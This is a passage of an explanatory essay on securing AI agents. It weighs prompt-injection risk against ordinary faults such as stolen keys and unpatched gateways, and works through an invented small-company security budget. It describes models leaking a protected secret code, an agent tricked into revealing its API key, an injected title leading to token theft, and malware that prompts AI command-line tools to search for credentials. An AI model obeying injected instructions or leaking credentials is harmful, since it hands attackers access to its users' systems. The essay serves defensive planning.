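Recent measurements give little reason to think the problem has gone away. In the 2026 test of models told to protect a secret code, 296 out of 363 revealed it. That test measured leaks from a conversation, so it doesn't show how often an injected document can control an agent with tools. The rise from 13% to 21% that IBM reported covers every kind of AI incident, and some of it may reflect wider use of AI.

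An injected instruction could once do little more than spoil a summary, but it can do much more damage through an agent that can send emails and change code. IBM found that fewer than half of organisations were actively securing the accounts and credentials that programs and agents use.

Attackers will also adapt. If companies revoke leaked keys promptly and patch their servers, the remaining easy way in may be the model. Model-level defence would then matter more than past breaches suggest, and how much more depends on how well companies handle keys and patches. The slow patching and unrevoked keys of 2026 suggest that most criminals don't need to attack the model yet.

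Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to develop as the buffer overflow did. That flaw, common in software of the early 2000s, lets an attacker write outside a program's assigned memory. Programmers never eliminated it, but several layers of protection now prevent most of the harm. Many of the layers against prompt injection would be ordinary security measures, such as limited permissions and isolated environments. These measures don't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

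### How one attack leads to the other

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) argues that defenders should analyse conventional flaws and model weaknesses together, because a conventional flaw can enable an attack on the model, and such an attack can make a conventional breach worse.

At METR, a faulty login page let a stranger talk to an agent, which then gave away its API key. At Cline, according to an account relayed by LWN, a prompt injection in a title led to the theft of a publishing token. A more resistant model or better access control could have interrupted either attack. An investigator could reasonably classify the Cline case as prompt injection, stolen credentials or excessive permissions.

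A stolen credential can also make a model's safeguards irrelevant. Someone who can edit the system prompt or the chat template can write new instructions instead of tricking the model into ignoring the existing ones. Some of METR's keys gave access to models without the usual safeguards, so a thief who had one would not have needed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. If the weights leak, the thief can retrain the model, and the developer can lose much of the benefit of having trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

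Criminals have also used AI tools to find more credentials after an ordinary break-in. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, malware that checks an infected computer for AI command-line tools and gives them prepared prompts to search for configuration files. Removing old keys from those files would limit what could be found, even if the AI tool ran the search.

### One company's budget

Suppose a company with 20 employees has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and replies. The company has $13,000 to spend on security this year. It worries about four risks: a stolen API key, a stolen staff login, an unpatched AI gateway and an injected email that makes the agent send customer records to a stranger.

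The figures in this example are invented. The company estimates a 10% chance that a stolen key will cost it $50,000 this year, an expected loss of $5,000. It gives each of the other paths a 5% chance of costing it $200,000, an expected loss of $10,000 per path.

| Measure | Cost | Path it narrows | Reduction in loss | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate API keys with spending caps | $2,000 | Stolen key | 80% | $4,000 |
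| Multi-factor authentication | $3,000 | Stolen login | 80% | $8,000 |
| Gateway off the open internet, with prompt patching | $4,000 | Unpatched gateway | 80% | $8,000 |
| Employee approval before the agent sends customer records | $4,000 | Injected email | 70% | $7,000 |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | $12,000 | Injected email | 50% | $5,000 |

The first four measures would use the whole budget and save an expected $27,000, while the filter would use nearly all of it and save $5,000. If the company bought the filter after adding the approval step, the filter would save only another $1,500, because the approval step would already have prevented most of the loss.

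The approval step is an ordinary limit on permissions, but it defends against an attack on the model. Changes to the model much less often protect against ordinary faults. Better training or filtering, for example, would do almost nothing about a stolen key or an unpatched gateway. This is a good reason for a small company to start with ordinary measures.

The order in which to buy the measures depends on what the agent can do. If it handles too many emails for employees to approve its replies, the filter pays for itself once the yearly chance of a successful injection exceeds 12%. If the agent can also issue refunds, and an attack could cost $1 million, the threshold falls to 2.4%. The company estimates the chance at 5%, so in that case the filter would save an expected $25,000 a year. The company should then buy it first, because that is more than three times as much as any other single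 measure would save.
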